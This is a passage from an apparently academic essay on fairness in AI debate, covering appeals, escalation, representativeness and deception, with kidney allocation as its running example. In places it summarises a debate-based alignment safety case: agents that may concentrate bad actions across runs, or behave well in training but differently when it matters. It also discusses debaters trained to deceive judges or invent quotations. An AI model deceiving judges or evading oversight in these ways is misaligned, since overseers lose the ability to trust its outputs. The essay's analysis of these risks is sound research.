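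The same chief judge hears the appeal, so it may well repeat its mistake. Kang and colleagues did not measure how often the appeal helped. When they removed the whole arrangement of cooperating agents, accuracy on charges fell from 88.2% to 77.3%, but they did not test removing only the appeal.

*LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil cases, with a lawyer for each side at both the first trial and the appeal. A separate judge hears the appeal, but in the experiments the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, played both judges. The simulation copies the decision to appeal from the real case instead of leaving it to the agents. The simulated verdicts scored 8.17 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones at the first trial and 7.78 on appeal. These scores don't measure whether the appeals correct mistakes.

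Most of the lawyers' scores improved on appeal, when they had the first judgment to work from. But four of the six models became worse at assembling evidence. Kimi-K2.5's score, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Zuo and colleagues suggest that handling new evidence is harder than reusing an established record. This could be a problem for appeals in AI debate, since new evidence is often the best reason to reopen a question.

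An appeal also differs from repeating the debate. *AppellateGen* (2026), a collection of 7,351 first judgments paired with their appeals, describes the second judge's job as comparing the original judgment with the complaints against it. Its labels record any new facts and the reason for each reversal. A developer who kept similar records could tell whether appeals succeeded because the debaters missed something or because the judge made a mistake.

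### When an appeal reduces error

Suppose each judge is wrong with probability p, and the two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The loser appeals a wrong verdict with probability a and a right one with probability b, and the second verdict replaces the first. If the first judge was wrong, the second is wrong with probability p + ρ(1 − p). If the first was right, the second is wrong with probability p(1 − ρ). The final error rate is

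E = p[(1 − a) + a(p + ρ(1 − p))] + (1 − p)b·p(1 − ρ).

The first part covers wrong verdicts that nobody appeals or that survive an appeal. The second covers right verdicts that an appeal overturns. The formula simplifies to

E = p − p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)(a − b).

Appeals therefore reduce error only if losers appeal wrong verdicts more often than right ones. The reduction is also smaller the more often the two judges make the same errors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 debates when each judge is wrong 20% of the time.

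| Who appeals | ρ | Appeals | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loser | 0 | 1,000 | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| Every loser | 0.7 | 1,000 | 48 | 48 | 200 |
| 90% of wrongly beaten losers, 30% of others | 0 | 420 | 144 | 48 | 104 |
| 90% of wrongly beaten losers, 30% of others | 0.7 | 420 | 43 | 14 | 171 |

If every loser appeals, the second judge's rulings introduce as many errors as they correct. If appeals are selective and the judges' errors are independent, the error rate falls from 20% to about 10%. A majority vote of three independent judges would do equally well but take 3,000 readings instead of 1,420. When the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.7, selective appeals reduce the error rate only to about 17%.

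A better second judge helps more. If the second judge is wrong only 5% of the time, independently of the first, the same 420 appeals leave 41 wrong verdicts. Sending all 1,000 debates to the better judge would leave 50. Selective appeals do slightly better while using the better judge less than half as often, because the loser's decision to appeal is evidence about the verdict.

The calculation assumes that a loser's decision to appeal depends only on whether the verdict was wrong. But losers may appeal hard cases more often, and the second judge may also find those cases harder.

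For the transplant question, a developer can't calculate these error rates and can only count how many appeals succeed. A high reversal rate doesn't show that appeals work, since in the first row of the table 320 of 1,000 verdicts change and the error rate stays the same.

### Making losers selective

In most AI debates, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a losing debater has a strong incentive to appeal if there is no penalty for doing so. Debaters may also overestimate their chances. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* found that models were overconfident even when debating copies of themselves, where each side's chance of winning had to be 50%.

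One remedy is to charge a fee for appeals. If V is the value of winning and s is the chance of reversal, an appeal is worthwhile when sV is more than the fee. If judges err independently, each 20% of the time, a debater who should have won has an 80% chance of reversal and one who deserved to lose has a 20% chance. When debaters know which they are, any fee between 0.2V and 0.8V deters only those who deserved to lose. When they can't tell, they all estimate a 32% chance and make the same choice, so the fee doesn't separate them. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the chances fall to 24% and 6%, and a fee of 0.3V would deter everyone.

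In training, a developer could subtract the appeal fee from the debater's reward. Over many debates, the debater might learn which losses are worth appealing.

Some blockchain systems already charge for appeals. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes a network in which validators, who run different AI models, vote on the results of transactions. Anyone can appeal within a time limit by paying a deposit. New validators decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, one of them makes a fresh evaluation, which the old and new validators review together. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators. Successful appellants receive a reward, and unsuccessful ones may lose their deposit.

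*Accord* (2026) describes an arbitration system whose panels grow on appeal from 3 jurors to 7, then 15, then 31. The first appeal costs 15 times a juror's fee: 7 to pay the new jurors, 7 as a refundable deposit, and 1 toward a bounty. An appellant who wins recovers the deposit and receives a bounty of 2 fees, so even a justified appeal costs 6 fees. A wrong verdict may also go unappealed, because someone who benefits from it can pay the loser to let the deadline pass. A hospital that funds a patients' association might have similar influence over whether the association appeals.

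Bigger panels may not be much better, although GenLayer relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. At the error correlation Kohli measured, going from 3 judges to 31 raises the number of effective votes only from 1.6 to 2.2.

A developer can also restrict the grounds for appeal. Kang and colleagues require that the case text support any objection. This keeps out invented complaints, but it also excludes complaints about what the text omits. For example, a patient might reasonably object that the survival figures left out people whom hospitals had refused to put on the list.

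The wording of the question used to screen appeals can greatly affect how well a person or model identifies valid ones. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three AI judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation was valid if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved. When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two marks, and they rated a valid explanation above an invalid one only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether changing the named facts would get the request approved, two judges rated the valid explanation higher 97% and 92% of the time, and the third did so 67% of the time.

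Someone screening appeals should therefore ask whether the alleged mistake would have changed the verdict. In AI debate, the developer can test this by correcting the mistake in the transcript and having the judge read it again.

### Choosing a different reviewer

Yang and colleagues paired AI judges that could rebut each other for up to three rounds. Pairing the weak Qwen3-1.7B with one of three stronger models raised accuracy by about 29 to 32 percentage points. Pairs of models from the same family, or of two strong models, gained only 0.5 to 5 points.

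These figures may overstate the benefit of a stronger reviewer. If the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and nobody logged how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore come from readable verdicts replacing unreadable ones.

A stronger reviewer can also repeat the first judge's mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases that a cheap judge had confidently got wrong. Language models judging the same cases gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, but an appeal from the cheap judge to one of these models would rarely have changed the result.

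### Escalating doubtful verdicts

Escalation sends a verdict for further review without anyone having to appeal. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three AI judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, assess each case independently. If they disagree on any label, GPT-6 Astra decides. Escalating when judges disagree avoids the problem of losers who always appeal, but misses mistakes that all three judges share.

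Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how much this matters. Three small models judged whether short factual claims were true. The researchers had made half of the claims false by changing a number or a name. In some procedures, the same three models judged a claim again with a reliable reference text in front of them. The results for changed numbers were:

| Procedure | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judgments using a reference |
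|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Recheck claims when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Recheck every accepted claim | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim with a reference | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Rechecking only the claims the judges disagreed on still let through a fifth of the false claims, because all three judges had accepted them. Rechecking every accepted claim caught every false claim, but it left 42% of the true claims rejected. That procedure is like allowing only one side to appeal. It makes sense if accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one, but in a dispute between two groups of patients it would be unfair to one of them.

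The judges were the same in every procedure, so an appeal to the same judge can work if it brings good new evidence. In a test on scientific claims with a weak search tool, rechecking cut false acceptances from 21% to about 2%, but also cut true acceptances from 60% to about 30%. Reference texts also made the judges worse at rejecting self-contradictory claims. No reference text contains the right answer for a debate on kidney policy.

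*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) added a trial stage to a system that looks for flaws in computer science papers. When one AI reviewer reports a serious and debatable flaw, another reads the whole paper and defends it. A jury of models then looks at the relevant passages, and a larger panel can take over if the jurors don't agree enough. In a test on six papers, experts agreed with 88.1% of the system's verdicts with the trial and 72.8% without it.

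The trial worked best when the system used it selectively. Without the rules that decide which flaws go to trial, agreement with experts fell by 7.5 points and the time per paper rose from 2.4 to 3.5 hours. The experiment added a defence as well as new judges and did not measure the larger panel's effect separately, so part of the gain may come from a better first hearing. AI debate could copy the trial's third verdict, which upholds the criticism but leaves the decision to the paper's author.

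### Correcting a trained model

When verdicts serve as training rewards, a late appeal can't restore the model to what it was. The wrong reward has already changed the model slightly, and later training has built on that change. The developer could go back to a saved copy but would lose everything the model had learned since, so repair usually means more training.

The developer could instead hold back each reward until the time for appeals has passed. The delay is probably not worthwhile, because random errors do little harm in training and a similar judge is likely to repeat systematic ones on appeal. The developer would do better to use appeals to look for patterns of error in a sample of verdicts, then fix the judge and retrain the model.

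*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies heavily on later correction. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, before the developer resets everything. A debate checks every action, and the developer retrains the agent after every k actions. The safety argument has four main claims: training has taught the system to play the debate game well, a system that plays well is rarely wrong, continued training keeps its error rate low during use, and the few remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

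The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting. Let d be the most harm that a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions made before the next round of training. The setting is low-stakes if d × k, the most harm possible between rounds, is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, relative to a system that always does what people want, grows at most in proportion to dk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would then cause at most about ten times the loss.

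The sketch uses Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause a disaster. It gives no value for Z, so a developer would have to estimate one by studying the possible threats. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad, so that it takes one bad action on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of disaster is 63% when Z is 1 and about one in nine million when Z is 10.

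If the agent's bad actions are not independent and it can concentrate them in a few runs, the same average error rate guarantees only that the chance of reaching ten is at most 10%. The sketch calls for resetting the data centre between runs, partly to make such coordination harder. It also calls for a separate checker to debate each finished research paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

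According to the sketch, its third and fourth claims fail when a single error can be grave, because retraining would come too late and a system might behave well in training but differently when it matters. One suggestion is to debate each possible action before the agent takes it. The sketch also states that its overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

Continued training also can't correct a judge's systematic errors if the same judge provides the new rewards. If the judge undervalues evidence from patients, every round of training teaches the model to undervalue it too. The sketch depends on human judgments being right often enough, and it excludes questions involving values, such as the transplant question.

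Repair can also change a policy without anyone deciding to change it. A retrained adviser might start telling hospitals to rank patients differently. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes requiring a new official process when an update effectively changes the rule a government system applies. It also proposes that agencies record each system's purpose, tests and versions. With such a record, a patient could find out whether the advice that affected them came from the old model or the repaired one.

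### What people think of reviews

In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed submissions about how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. Most proposals relied on existing processes, such as complaints, ombudsmen and human review, and few considered whether these would suit algorithms. These processes are meant to catch human mistakes. A human who rereads an AI debate, for example, may see nothing wrong with a verdict that would have changed if the order of the speeches had been swapped, so the reviewer needs to be able to rerun the judge.

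In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues had people choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In the later experiment on AI hiring, people valued a review just as much when it had few errors to correct. Both experiments suggest that people want more from a review than a lower error rate.

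But human involvement may not always make a decision seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the chance to contest a decision improved perceived fairness, but human oversight had no detectable effect. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which people preferred human reviewers, because people can prefer one system to another without rating either as unfair.

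People's sense of unfairness is also a poor guide to which verdicts need an appeal. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that people's fairness ratings depended more on whether they got a good outcome than on whether they were told the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups. People will therefore tend to appeal sound decisions that go against them and accept biased ones that benefit them.

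A right of appeal can make a procedure seem fairer without making it more accurate. If every loser appeals to an equally good judge, everyone gets a second hearing but the error rate stays the same. A developer who advertises an appeals process should therefore publish how often appeals succeed, on what grounds, and how the process performs on questions with known answers.

### Who could appeal the transplant verdict

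The losing debater could appeal most easily, because it knows the transcript and can respond within seconds. But it has no stake in who gets a kidney, and would appeal only because its training rewards winning. The hospital has a stake but will challenge only verdicts it dislikes. The hospital has little reason to look for mistakes in a verdict that favours a ranking that improves its published survival rates.

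A patient who moves down the list has a much better reason to appeal but may not know the debate took place. The hospital would have to tell patients it had used the advice, explain how to challenge it, and provide the transcript and the judge's instructions. Patients who move up by mistake are unlikely to complain. People who will need a kidney in ten years can't appeal now, but a patients' association or a public advocate could appeal for them.

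Patients should not have to pay a fee to appeal, because it would mostly deter those with little money, whereas a fee taken from a debater's reward deters debaters with weak cases. The developer could instead limit appeals to checkable grounds, such as a false survival figure, missing evidence, confusion between the two meanings of "expected years", or a verdict that changes with the speaking order.

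A patient whose only objection is that age should not count has no error to point to. A second judge might agree with the patient, but a patient on the other side could then appeal with an equally good argument. That disagreement should go to whoever is responsible for transplant policy, because another debate would only replace one judge's values with another's.

Patients can also appeal against their own place on the list, for instance because the hospital recorded the wrong diagnosis. Such an appeal can leave the policy unchanged, but if one patient moves up, someone else moves down and should have a chance to respond. An appeal against the policy affects everyone on the list, so the hospital has to decide which ranking to use until the appeal is over. Whichever it uses, some patients will receive kidneys in the meantime, and the hospital can't reverse those transplants if the final decision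 favors the other ranking.

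## Representativeness: whose concerns enter the debate

An appeal lets patients object after a verdict, but Leventhal wanted their concerns represented in every phase of the procedure. *What is procedural justice* points out that this could mean a say in the argument, the decision, or both.

In Tyler's Chicago interviews, 62% of respondents said they had at least some opportunity to present their case, but only 41% felt they had at least some influence over the decision. The correlation between the two answers was .56, so each accounts for only about 31% of the variance in the other. Tyler combined them into one score for representation, so we can't tell from its weight of .17 whether people wanted the opportunity or the influence. Earlier studies he cites found that the opportunity mattered more than the influence, or that only the opportunity mattered.

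In a debate about kidneys, patients have a say in the argument if their concerns reach the judge, and a say in the decision if they help to judge or help set the judge's options. Giving two debaters equal turns guarantees neither, because the turns are divided between two answers, not between groups of people. A design can also provide only one kind of say. For example, an AI judge might read fifty statements from patients who have no vote, or a jury of patients might vote after reading only the hospital's briefing.

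### Missing positions and absent people

In the transplant debate, people could answer "no" to ranking patients by expected years of life for different reasons. Some want a lottery. Others want to put need first and give the next kidney to whoever is most likely to die soon without one. Still others think an AI adviser should refuse to rank patients at all, and would object just as much if it recommended a lottery.

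Suppose 40 of 100 patients favour ranking by years of life, 25 favour need, 20 a lottery, and 15 a refusal to rank. In a yes-or-no vote on ranking by years of life, "no" would win by 60 to 40. The hospital would have rejected the most popular option without learning what to do instead. The debater arguing for "no" also has no reason to present all three alternatives, because it only has to defeat "yes". It will use whichever objection works best on the judge.

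*Designing for Disagreement* (2026) describes a similar choice for robots that have too little time to help everyone. They could help the most urgent cases first, follow the queue, or start with vulnerable groups. The paper argues that, because reasonable people disagree about these rules, building one in as a silent default commits the robot to a contested value.

A debater could argue well for a lottery without any patient having contributed, so adding the missing positions would not ensure that patients are represented. Consulting patients would not ensure that every position is heard either, since a hundred of them could give evidence without mentioning a lottery. Their experience can still help the judge weigh the positions already in the debate. Someone who gave up work because of dialysis, for example, gives the judge a reason to take years of waiting more seriously, even without proposing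 a new way to allocate kidneys. The hardest people to include are those who are not on the waiting list, such as patients whose doctors never referred them and people who will need a kidney in ten years.

AI debaters are unlikely to fill these gaps unprompted. In their 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that their four models consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. People who would keep the promise are represented in that debate only if the experimenter assigns a model to argue their side.

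Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports a broader test in which groups of five AI agents held 1,980 discussions on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents rated a set of considerations and ranked policies before and after each discussion. The AI groups started with about a third of the diversity of the human assemblies, measured as the average distance between two members' answers. Giving the agents personas did not make them deliberate as people do. Yet the discussions were about as respectful and well reasoned as human ones, so a reader of the transcripts might not notice the lack of diversity.

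### Four remedies

| Remedy | Phase it covers | Kind of say | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two sides | Ground rules and information gathering | In the argument, if the added sides reflect affected people's views | Yes, with AI agents that send their positions to a mediator |
| Debaters briefed with affected people's statements | Information gathering | In the argument | Apparently not in AI debate |
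| Affected people choose the question and options | Ground rules | Partly in the decision | Not in AI debate, but Oregon asked the public for the values behind a health-care ranking |
| Judges who mirror the population | Selection of agents and decision structure | In the decision | Only with AI personas |

Adding debaters does not necessarily add positions. In one version of the D3 system that Harrasse and colleagues describe, several advocates work in parallel, but they defend the answers already under comparison. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) goes further by having AI agents that stand in for lawmakers each write a position on a bill. A mediator model reads the positions in random order and drafts several statements meant to bridge them. The agents evaluate the drafts, and the mediator uses their feedback in the next round.

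Every position reaches the mediator this way, but the agents never see or answer one another directly. AI debate depends on an opponent with a reason to expose false claims. A three-way debate would let the agents argue directly but weaken that reason, because two of them could gain by attacking the third and ignoring each other's errors.

A developer could instead hold a series of two-sided debates, with each winner facing the next option. The order can then decide the result. Suppose that three equally large groups of patients have these preferences, from best to worst:

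- years of life, need, lottery
- need, lottery, years of life
- lottery, years of life, need.

Two groups out of three prefer years of life to need, two prefer need to a lottery, and two prefer a lottery to years of life. If the verdicts follow these majorities, the option that enters last always wins.

*Statements from affected people.* A debater that receives patients' statements will quote the ones that help it win, so the judge should also receive all the statements directly. Collecting them takes time, and a developer may be tempted to have AI personas write them. This is risky because personas can answer differently from the people they represent. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys and compared their answers with those of real respondents in the same demographic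 groups. The average gap was 29 percentage points. On one housing question, 98% of the personas chose a position that 53% of the public had chosen.

The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Personas with a full life story were no closer to the public than those with only a sex, age, education and region.

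Discussion did not make the personas a better substitute for the public. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed position over three rounds. In five of the six models Jang and colleagues tested, the groups reached nearly the same positions when the agents could not see one another's contributions, which suggests that persuasion explained little of the change in those models. The agents were better at producing arguments, and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a discussion. A developer could use them to draft a list of considerations for real patients to correct and extend, but not to estimate how many patients hold each view.

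*Choosing the question.* When Oregon reformed its basic health services, it used public hearings, community meetings and an opinion survey to find out which values should guide its ranking of treatments. Nagel's *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions* reports that observers praised the effort but argues that flaws in its design undercut it. Careful discussion takes time, and generally the more time it takes, the fewer people will volunteer. A survey can reach a typical patient but leaves little room for discussion, while an evening meeting allows discussion but attracts people with free evenings and strong opinions. Inviting a random sample of patients and paying them for their time would reduce the problem.

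Affected people who write the options have some control over the decision even if they never vote, because the judge can choose only from the options listed. In the transplant debate, they could add the lottery and the refusal to rank as options.

*Judges who resemble the population* Mansbridge, in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, answers her title's question with a "contingent yes". She argues that representatives who share a disadvantaged group's experience serve it better in some circumstances, such as when the group mistrusts outsiders or its interests are not yet clearly defined. Few patients will have thought about how an AI adviser ranks them, so their interests in the matter may well be unsettled. A judge who has been on dialysis may recognise a problem that no patient organisation has raised yet.

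However, a small panel cannot accurately represent a population. If a group makes up 5% of the people affected, a random panel of seven has a 70% chance of including none of them (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), and it takes about 60 judges to bring that chance below 5%. The developer also has to decide which population the panel should represent. A sample of the general public would include hardly anyone who needs a kidney, and a sample of the waiting list would leave out everyone whose doctor never referred them.

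### Debates on contested questions

The experiments on contested questions were not designed to have representative judges. Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with strong prior beliefs, so they surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing both reliable and unreliable sources. The judges could question these sources but not open them.

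| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points and left them only two points apart, so a judge's group made little difference. The advantage over consultancy is probably somewhat inflated, because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge the debates, although those judges started only slightly more accurate. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their judges do not represent the American population. An even split between mainstream and sceptical views is useful for comparing the two groups but does not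 reflect how common either view is.

They also gave AI judges personas that matched the human judges' demographics and beliefs. This raised accuracy after a debate from 69.8% to as much as 78.5%, but it did not make the AI judges decide more like the people they imitated. They agreed with those people on 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. Some agreement is inevitable when both judges are usually right. If a person is right with probability a and an AI judge with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

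ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 0.701, accuracy alone would lead AI judges with personas to agree with their human counterparts 61% of the time, and those without personas 58% of the time. Actual agreement was only about five points higher for the judges with personas, compared with ten points for those without. A panel of such personas might look like a cross-section of the public and answer factual questions well without voting as the public would.

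In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the people who judged debates on little-known technologies were all native English speakers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Both studies used factual claims, so neither shows how people judge a debate about values.

The 2025 experiment on subjective questions covered values, but the only judge of its debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small AI model whose verdicts seem to have depended heavily on its prior beliefs. The university debaters who rated AI debates for *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* did not say which policy they would adopt.

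*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) asked six participants for their own views on 20 social issues. They watched AI-generated debates on these issues, performed as Japanese rap battles, and changed their stance in 63 of 120 cases. In all 21 cases where a participant had been undecided beforehand, the participant moved to another answer. The study counts this as help in forming an opinion. It could also be a side effect of seeing only two positions, since an undecided person may reject both, and six participants are too few to tell which explanation is right.

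When a question has no known correct answer, researchers need another way to judge whether a change of opinion is good. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares changes of opinion after talking to an AI model with those in deliberative polls, which survey people before and after balanced information and discussion. Its 4,088 American participants each talked to a single model, and about 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The same comparison would work for AI debate. A random sample of patients could read the transplant debate while another sample discussed the question with doctors and one another. If only the readers moved sharply towards one policy, the developer would have reason to distrust the debate.

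### When most people are wrong

The main objection to representative judges is that they will share the public's mistakes. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people who started with the true general belief were right about 70% of the time after a debate, and people with the false belief 44%. If a share s of the population holds the false belief, a randomly chosen judge is right with probability

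0.70 − 0.26s.

That is 65% when a fifth of people are mistaken, but 49% when four fifths are. A majority vote can make this worse, as it did on panels of AI judges where most held the false belief. Rahman and colleagues found a much smaller gap between their groups, so the harm from representation depends on how closely the disputed claim is tied to the mistaken belief. On a question such as whether a survival model works for older patients, a developer should prefer judges who understand statistics over judges who are representative of the patients on the waiting list.

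Values are different because the judges' own values are part of what the verdict decides. In the earlier example, the ranking was worth adopting for anyone who would give up less than 0.67 years of life to spare patients a year of waiting. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would give up 0.8 years and the other 40 would give up 0.5. A representative panel would vote against the ranking. A panel of health economists who would all give up 0.5 years would vote for it, without knowing any fact that the patients had missed. Adding judges can cancel out random errors, but it cannot establish which side of a disagreement about values is right. Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" as a bottleneck in the supervision of AI, separate from biased judgement.

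Judges chosen for their skill could therefore work out the threshold, and a representative group of affected people could say which side of it they are on. These tasks will not be fully separate, because values can rest on factual mistakes. Someone who thinks dialysis is a minor inconvenience may care little about waiting times, then change their mind after hearing from patients. So the group would need to read the factual debate before answering.

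Moral realists can reply that a majority may be wrong about values too, but without a way to check which values are right, a developer cannot use this point to choose judges with better values.

A greater difficulty is that affected people have a stake in the verdict. If most people on the waiting list are young, a panel with the same makeup may favour the young out of self-interest, which Leventhal's bias suppression rule is meant to prevent. Letting patients contribute to the argument causes less trouble, because a judge can hear a patient's evidence and take into account the patient's interest in the result. If patients are the judges, the developer could seat equal numbers of people who would gain and lose from the ranking, but the panel would then no longer be representative of the list.

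## Ethicality: deception, manipulation and arguing for a side one thinks false

A debate can represent every group of patients and still contain lies. Leventhal's ethicality rule requires a procedure to fit the fundamental moral standards of the person judging it, but doesn't supply those standards. An observer can test consistency by rerunning a debate, and correctability by looking for a way to appeal. To test ethicality, the observer first has to decide which conduct is wrong, and people disagree about that. Suppose a developer makes a model argue against the answer it gave when asked alone who should get a kidney. One patient may accept this as the kind of advocacy a lawyer does, while another may consider it lying.

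People's views of deception are inconsistent even in ordinary life. Alexander and Sherwin (2003), who compare how moral theory and law treat deception, describe this contradiction and say that people, especially socially successful ones, have a highly developed sense of when to mislead. They quote a Chinese story in which the commander Chu-ko Liang orders his troops to lay down their banners, open the four gates and sweep the streets as an army approaches. The enemy general suspects an ambush and hurries away, though Chu-ko Liang has told him nothing false. A debater can similarly mislead a judge with true statements, so a ban on lying would satisfy people who object to false statements but not people who object to deception in general.

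Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, describes how researchers from 1986 onwards separated the rules of a procedure from how officials treat people while carrying it out, including whether they show respect and give truthful reasons. Ratings of procedures and of truthful explanations tend to correlate in the .60s, so the two are related but distinct. In AI debate, the developer could follow fair rules while the debaters lie to the judge, or the debaters could be honest while the developer misleads patients about how the debate worked. Tyler's Chicago respondents gave honesty one of the larger weights, so either failure could damage perceived fairness if people found out.

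### The case against assigned falsehoods

The hardest case for ethicality is a debater that has to defend an answer it represents as false. This means that the model reliably gives a different answer when nobody has assigned it a side. The argument against training such a debater has four premises:

1. Training rewards the debater for making a false answer convincing, so it teaches skilled deception.
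2. The debater aims this deception at the judge.
3. A model that learns to deceive in debates may also deceive people elsewhere.
4. It is wrong to train a system to deceive people without a very good reason.

A debater that doesn't choose its answer can't learn honesty from the higher average reward for right answers. A defender of debate could argue that this reward should discourage lies, since if the judge is right 80% of the time, the right answer earns four times as much as the wrong one. But in training like that of Kenton and colleagues, the model makes several attempts at the same turn, and the developer reinforces whichever attempts earn more. If the assigned answer is false, every attempt defends it, and the one that fools the judge most gets the most reward. When the Google DeepMind team told its solver to give wrong answers, the solver could ignore the instruction and solve the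 problem. A debater assigned a false answer would lose if it argued for the right one.

The judge is also in a different position from a theatre audience, which hears falsehoods without coming to believe them. A debater with a false answer wins only if the judge sides with that answer. Whether this wrongs the judge depends mostly on what the judge knew and agreed to.

### Disclosure, opponents and the comparison with lawyers

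The usual defence of having an AI argue for a side it thinks false is that everyone knows the sides are assigned, because the developer tells the judge, and that an opponent answers every claim. Defenders also argue that lawyers and student debaters argue for sides they think false without being considered liars.

Disclosure has some value, but the judge learns only that one debater is defending a false answer, not which one. Disclosure also doesn't reach the people who later use the trained model and have never heard of the debates.

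An opponent gives the judge more protection, provided that the opponent knows when a claim is false. Two copies of a model may share a mistake, in which case neither will expose it. The protection also ends with the debate, because a user who asks the trained model a question gets its answer without a second model there to object.

The comparison with lawyers supports arguing for a conclusion one thinks is false, but not presenting false facts. A lawyer may ask a court to acquit a client the lawyer thinks is guilty, but in most legal systems may not present evidence the lawyer knows is false. A lawyer could lose their licence for inventing quotations, as critics did for a weak judge in the August 2026 training runs. A debater defending a wrong answer also has no client with a right to a defence. The comparison works better for a solver-and-critic design, where the critic need only test the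 solver's proof, as a defence lawyer need only test the prosecution's proof without proving an alternative story.

Student debaters often argue for sides they reject, but a tournament judge usually votes for the team that debated better, and nobody expects the judge to adopt the motion as policy. In AI debate, the judge votes for an answer, and a hospital, for example, may act on that answer.

Human debaters with assigned sides are not a simple model of honesty either. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes a study in which participants had to argue for a given statement whatever they believed. The researchers classified each text as deceptive or truthful by comparing it with the writer's own belief. They suggest that signs of deception may have been weak because the writers had no personal stake in the statements. An AI debater has no personal stake either, so a judge probably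 won't catch it deceiving by looking for signs of nervousness. The researchers also cite earlier findings that people become more certain of an attitude after stating it. If the same happens with assigned positions, even student debating may change the debaters' beliefs.

Assigned sides seem most acceptable on questions of value. A model that would otherwise recommend ranking patients by expected years of life can present the best case for a lottery without saying anything false, and hearing that case helps the judge. The objection still applies if the model invents a survival figure to support the lottery. A developer could let debaters argue for any conclusion but penalise false statements of fact. The penalty would have to come from something other than the judge's vote, such as the software that checked quotations in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

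### Do AI debaters argue better for what they believe?

Assigning a model to argue for an answer it thinks is false does less harm if models argue badly for answers they reject, because judges will seldom believe those answers. In 2025, Carro and colleagues used subjective questions to test whether models do argue badly in such cases.

Carro and colleagues asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for a clear stance on each question five times, and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They measured variation in the answers by entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and reaches log 3, or about 1.10, when it splits evenly between two answers and a refusal. The models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021, so they hardly ever changed their answers. But the prompt did not allow a neutral stance, so a model with no view had to produce one.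 Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief relatively weak.

In the simultaneous debates, every model argued both sides of all 145 questions that survived the paraphrase test. The instructions made winning the primary objective and banned conceding. To compare persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

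1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Based on these ratings, o3 should beat Claude 64% of the time, and it won 61%. The researchers then rated each model as two separate players, one arguing for its belief and one against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for what they believed. In consultancy, too, models won more often when they defended their own belief.

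A second test suggested the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also rated them as slightly more aggressive, judging them "less attacking" in 46.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

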